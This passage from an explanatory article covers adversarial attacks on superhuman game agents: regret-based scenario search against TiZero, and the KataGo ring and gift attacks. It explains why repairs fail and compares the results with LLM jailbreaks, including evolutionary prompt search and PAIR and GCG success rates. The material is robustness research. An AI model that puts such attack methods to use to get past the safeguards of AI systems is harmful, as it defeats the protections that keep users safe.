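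$$J(\rho, \pi) - J(\pi, \pi),$$

where $\pi$ is TiZero and $\rho$ is a reference policy. A goal counts as 1 for the team that scores and −1 for the other, so the regret is positive when the reference policy does better against TiZero than TiZero does against itself.

The references were 48 of TiZero's checkpoints and three simple bots that come with the game. For each reference, MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells, assigns scenarios to cells by the ball's position, and keeps the scenario with the highest regret in each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored scenario, moves the players and ball slightly at random, and saves the result if its regret is higher than that of the scenario already in its cell.

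In the final scenarios, the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. On random scenarios, TiZero was slightly better than the references, so the search had found unusual situations in which TiZero plays badly rather than a general lack of skill. Videos of the worst scenarios showed TiZero passing to players who were clearly offside and shooting into its own goal. Its defenders also tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker could walk slowly past three of them and score.

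The search chooses positions directly, so some of these scenarios might never arise in a real match, whereas an adversary has to reach its winning position through legal play. Each regret estimate also averages only four repetitions, so the trainer should replay the worst scenarios to rule out luck. MADRID can also miss a weakness that TiZero shares with all 51 reference policies, because none of them would then do better than TiZero. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses a similar evolutionary search outside games to find prompts that make language models produce harmful or incorrect output.

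## Why weaknesses remain and how well repairs hold

The ring attack beat KataGo in about 97% of games at superhuman settings, and researchers have studied it more than most weaknesses of self-play agents. They have proposed several explanations for it, most of which are compatible with one another, and have tried three ways of repairing the weakness.

### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Strong Go players seldom build a large ring of stones around an enemy group unless the ring is already safe, so KataGo's self-play games contained few examples of such a ring being captured. Both sides also used the same network, so if it wrongly rated a threatened ring as safe, one side didn't defend the ring and the other didn't attack it. The game ended without a capture, and the result seemed to confirm the wrong estimate. Because rings decided so few self-play games, training did very little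 to correct the error.

KataGo's later training supports this explanation. Its creator, David Wu, reports in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a few tenths of a percent of self-play games were started with rings already on the board, and that within two months the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically. Wu infers that these positions had previously appeared in a much smaller share of games.

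### A counting rule that fails on rings

Rarity explains why training didn't correct the error, but not what caused it. Wu suspects that the network has a faulty way of counting liberties, the empty points that an opponent must fill to capture a group.

KataGo's network was convolutional, so at each layer, every point on the board received information only from the points around it. The network could count a long group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This method works for a line of stones, even one with branches, because there is only one route between any two stones. In a ring, the totals can travel around the loop and be counted again. The network might then count ten liberties for a ring that has five, making the group look safe when it is close to capture.

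Wu tested the idea by editing positions that the network misjudged. When the ring was no longer closed, the error disappeared, even though the group inside was still surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation but had not found the counting rule inside the network.

A transformer network, in which every point can use information from any other point directly, had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the whole cause. But Wu also argues that counting correctly requires keeping track of which points have already been counted, and that training does little to teach a network this when the simpler rule almost always works. That argument could apply to a transformer too.

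The weakness may not require self-play either. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks trained on the same million games between strong human players. Each played the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and in 24% against the one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The mixed network was also the stronger player, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that a shortage of relevant games can produce the weakness whether the games come from people or from self-play, and that the type of network affects how severe it is. The researchers didn't retrain the adversary against the mixed network, so the 24% is weak evidence of how well an attacker that adapts would do.

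### Why search doesn't correct the error

KataGo's search uses the network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the capture comes after those positions, every line can look safe. More search helps only if it reaches the capture while the ring can still escape, and an adversary can learn to make that harder. In one later attack, the adversary gave its surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so KataGo's last chance to save the ring probably came more moves before the capture.

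### Exact and approximate equilibria

An exact equilibrium policy would not have this weakness. Go is a finite game of perfect information, and its scoring usually includes a half point that prevents draws, so one colour can always force a win. An equilibrium policy would win every game with that colour, however strangely the opponent played. An adversary that played both colours equally often could therefore win at most half its games. The policy might misjudge positions that its own moves never allow, but no opponent could use those errors to beat it when it had the winning colour.

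KataGo only approximates such a policy, and it learns from the positions that its own games reach. Even if its average error over those positions is small, it can still lose nearly every game to the right opponent. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) compares the program with an exact solver on specially built endgame puzzles and finds that it has trouble competing with perfect play. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that even on a 9×9 board, most opening lines rated as draws have remained stable, but the evaluations of some other variations have swung widely since the 2024 version.

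### KataGo's own repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.1% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way, while the rest started normally. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent after other players found more such positions.

Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, said that most of KataGo's early improvement against the attack was in positions close to the final capture. Wu expected the program to remain exploitable for the time being, because the correct evaluations still had to spread back to earlier positions, where KataGo could avoid the danger.

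*Early adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's project website, describes tests of a KataGo network from May 2023. Even without search, the network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games. The researchers then trained the adversary further against this network. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000. It still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

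### Three defences against retrained adversaries

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues attacked two later KataGo networks and tested two defences of their own. One defence alternated between training the program and training its attacker. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won at different amounts of search by the victim. It also gives each adversary's total training computation as a percentage of the victim's, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from. By the same measure, the original attack used 10%.

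| Defended program | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary trained separately | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
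| Transformer | Retrained ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, in a shape where it could normally capture one stone back. The superko rule forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. In *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that the mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. The network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when Wu changed the superko rule. Wu's best guess is that the network never learned when the rule matters because such positions almost never occur.

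In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the retrained ring attack to KataGo's training. Another adversary then beat the May 2024 network with a larger ring.

People can learn these attacks too. *Positional adversarial training* describes how Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had used the original attack by hand, tried them against the December 2023 network. His gift attack worked only when KataGo played without search. The retrained ring attack took more than 20 attempts to succeed at 512 visits, but the larger ring worked on the third attempt at 4,096 visits.

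### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's own repair used a small number of hand-picked positions. Tseng and colleagues wanted to train the program against whatever attacks an adversary could find, so they repeated two steps nine times.

1. Train the program with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the adversary levels off.
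2. Train the adversary against the improved program until it wins most games at a chosen amount of search or reaches its computing limit.

With enough search, the program learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games, but it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were poor Go players. Its ordinary play also seems to have worsened, since the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits.

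Each version of the program generally beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every earlier round. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted instead that such training could go in circles, with the network learning to defend against rings in one corner and then forgetting that defence when the attacker switched to another. Each adversary also generally beat the earlier versions of the program. Matches against past opponents therefore showed progress on both sides, while the program remained vulnerable to the next variation.

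The variations differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. People find them about equally easy to defend against, but a defence the network learns against one often fails against another. Wu lists many other features that can change the fight, such as whether the ring has an eye, how solidly it is connected and whether the inner group is alive. Even ten independent yes-or-no features would give 1,024 kinds of position. An adversary gains nothing by exploring them all once it finds one that wins, so nine rounds would expose only a few.

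The training gave some protection against a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues started a separate adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack. The adversary still discovered a ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, far below the original attack's success rate against the undefended program.

### A transformer network

For the transformer test, the researchers trained a Go program from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. The program won two of three games against professional players, and *Vision transformer* estimates that it falls just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 visits.

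Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, similar to its low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Its total training compute was 467% of the transformer's, which looks high mainly because the transformer had so little training. Adapting the existing adversary took about 409 GPU-days, less than training the transformer. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause, since an opponent with identical strengths and habits may discourage exploration. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

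### Would a better opponent pool have found the flaw?

The adversary that discovered the ring attack served the same purpose as a league exploiter, so a league could have exposed the flaw if its exploiters had enough computation. But that adversary trained for a long time and found the attack only after researchers blocked the easier pass attack, so an exploiter with a short training limit would probably have missed it.

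More variety among ordinary opponents would probably not have been enough. Wu tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which other teams had trained separately, and all three badly misevaluated them. A pool of such programs would have varied in style but shared the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's training method might find and remove such attacks. PSRO would have to train a new best response in every round, much as the nine-round defence did, where training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. DeepNash's method prevents strategies from cycling, but cycling doesn't seem to be why the ring weakness persists, so the case for using it in Go is weaker. The researchers also propose generating many attacks with less computation, and programs that keep learning while an attacker searches for a weakness.

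### What a higher cost of attack achieves

All three defences nearly always stop the original adversary, which is useful protection against people who lack the computing power or skill to develop a new attack. More search also helps, but sixteen times as much reduced the larger ring's win rate only from 75% to 56%.

Adapting the attack did not take more computation with each KataGo repair. Starting from an existing adversary, the researchers needed about 1,155 further GPU-days for the May 2023 network, 1,098 for the December 2023 network and 293 for the May 2024 network. The last figure is 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo up to that point. A change in the training schedule may explain some of the drop. An attacker also has to do this training only once and can then use the adversary in any number of games.

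### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since these tests. According to the KataGo training website, the first official release with transformer support came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to transformer networks in late August. The site describes these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models.

Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they don't measure resistance to an adversary. The latest published attacks appear to be those on the May 2024 network, so the current program's robustness is unknown. The earlier transformer experiment gives reason to doubt that changing the network has removed the ring weakness, although Ju and colleagues' results suggest it could have become less severe.

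### The argument about other AI systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an unusually easy place to build a robust system. The programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can choose only among legal moves, and the ring attack gives defenders a clear target. If simple defences fail there, they are unlikely to work in more open-ended settings. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, are therefore unlikely to be fixed soon. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes a similar history outside games, in which each defence stops particular attacks and then someone finds a new attack.

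The comparison between Go programs and chatbots has limits. A chatbot can refuse a suspicious request, but a Go program must make a move, and misjudging one group can lose the game. A chatbot's developer can also watch for repeated attacks and update the model, while the Go adversaries trained against frozen copies of the program they attacked. KataGo's repair was modest too, since it changed less than 1% of the training games.

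Results from language models are somewhat more encouraging. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker model and a defender model against each other, then tested the defender with attacks that adapted to it. For one model, the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, fell from 45% to 7%, and that of GCG, which searches for effective strings of characters, fell from 62% to 25%. Another training method did slightly better against GCG, at 23%, but much worse against PAIR, at 37%.
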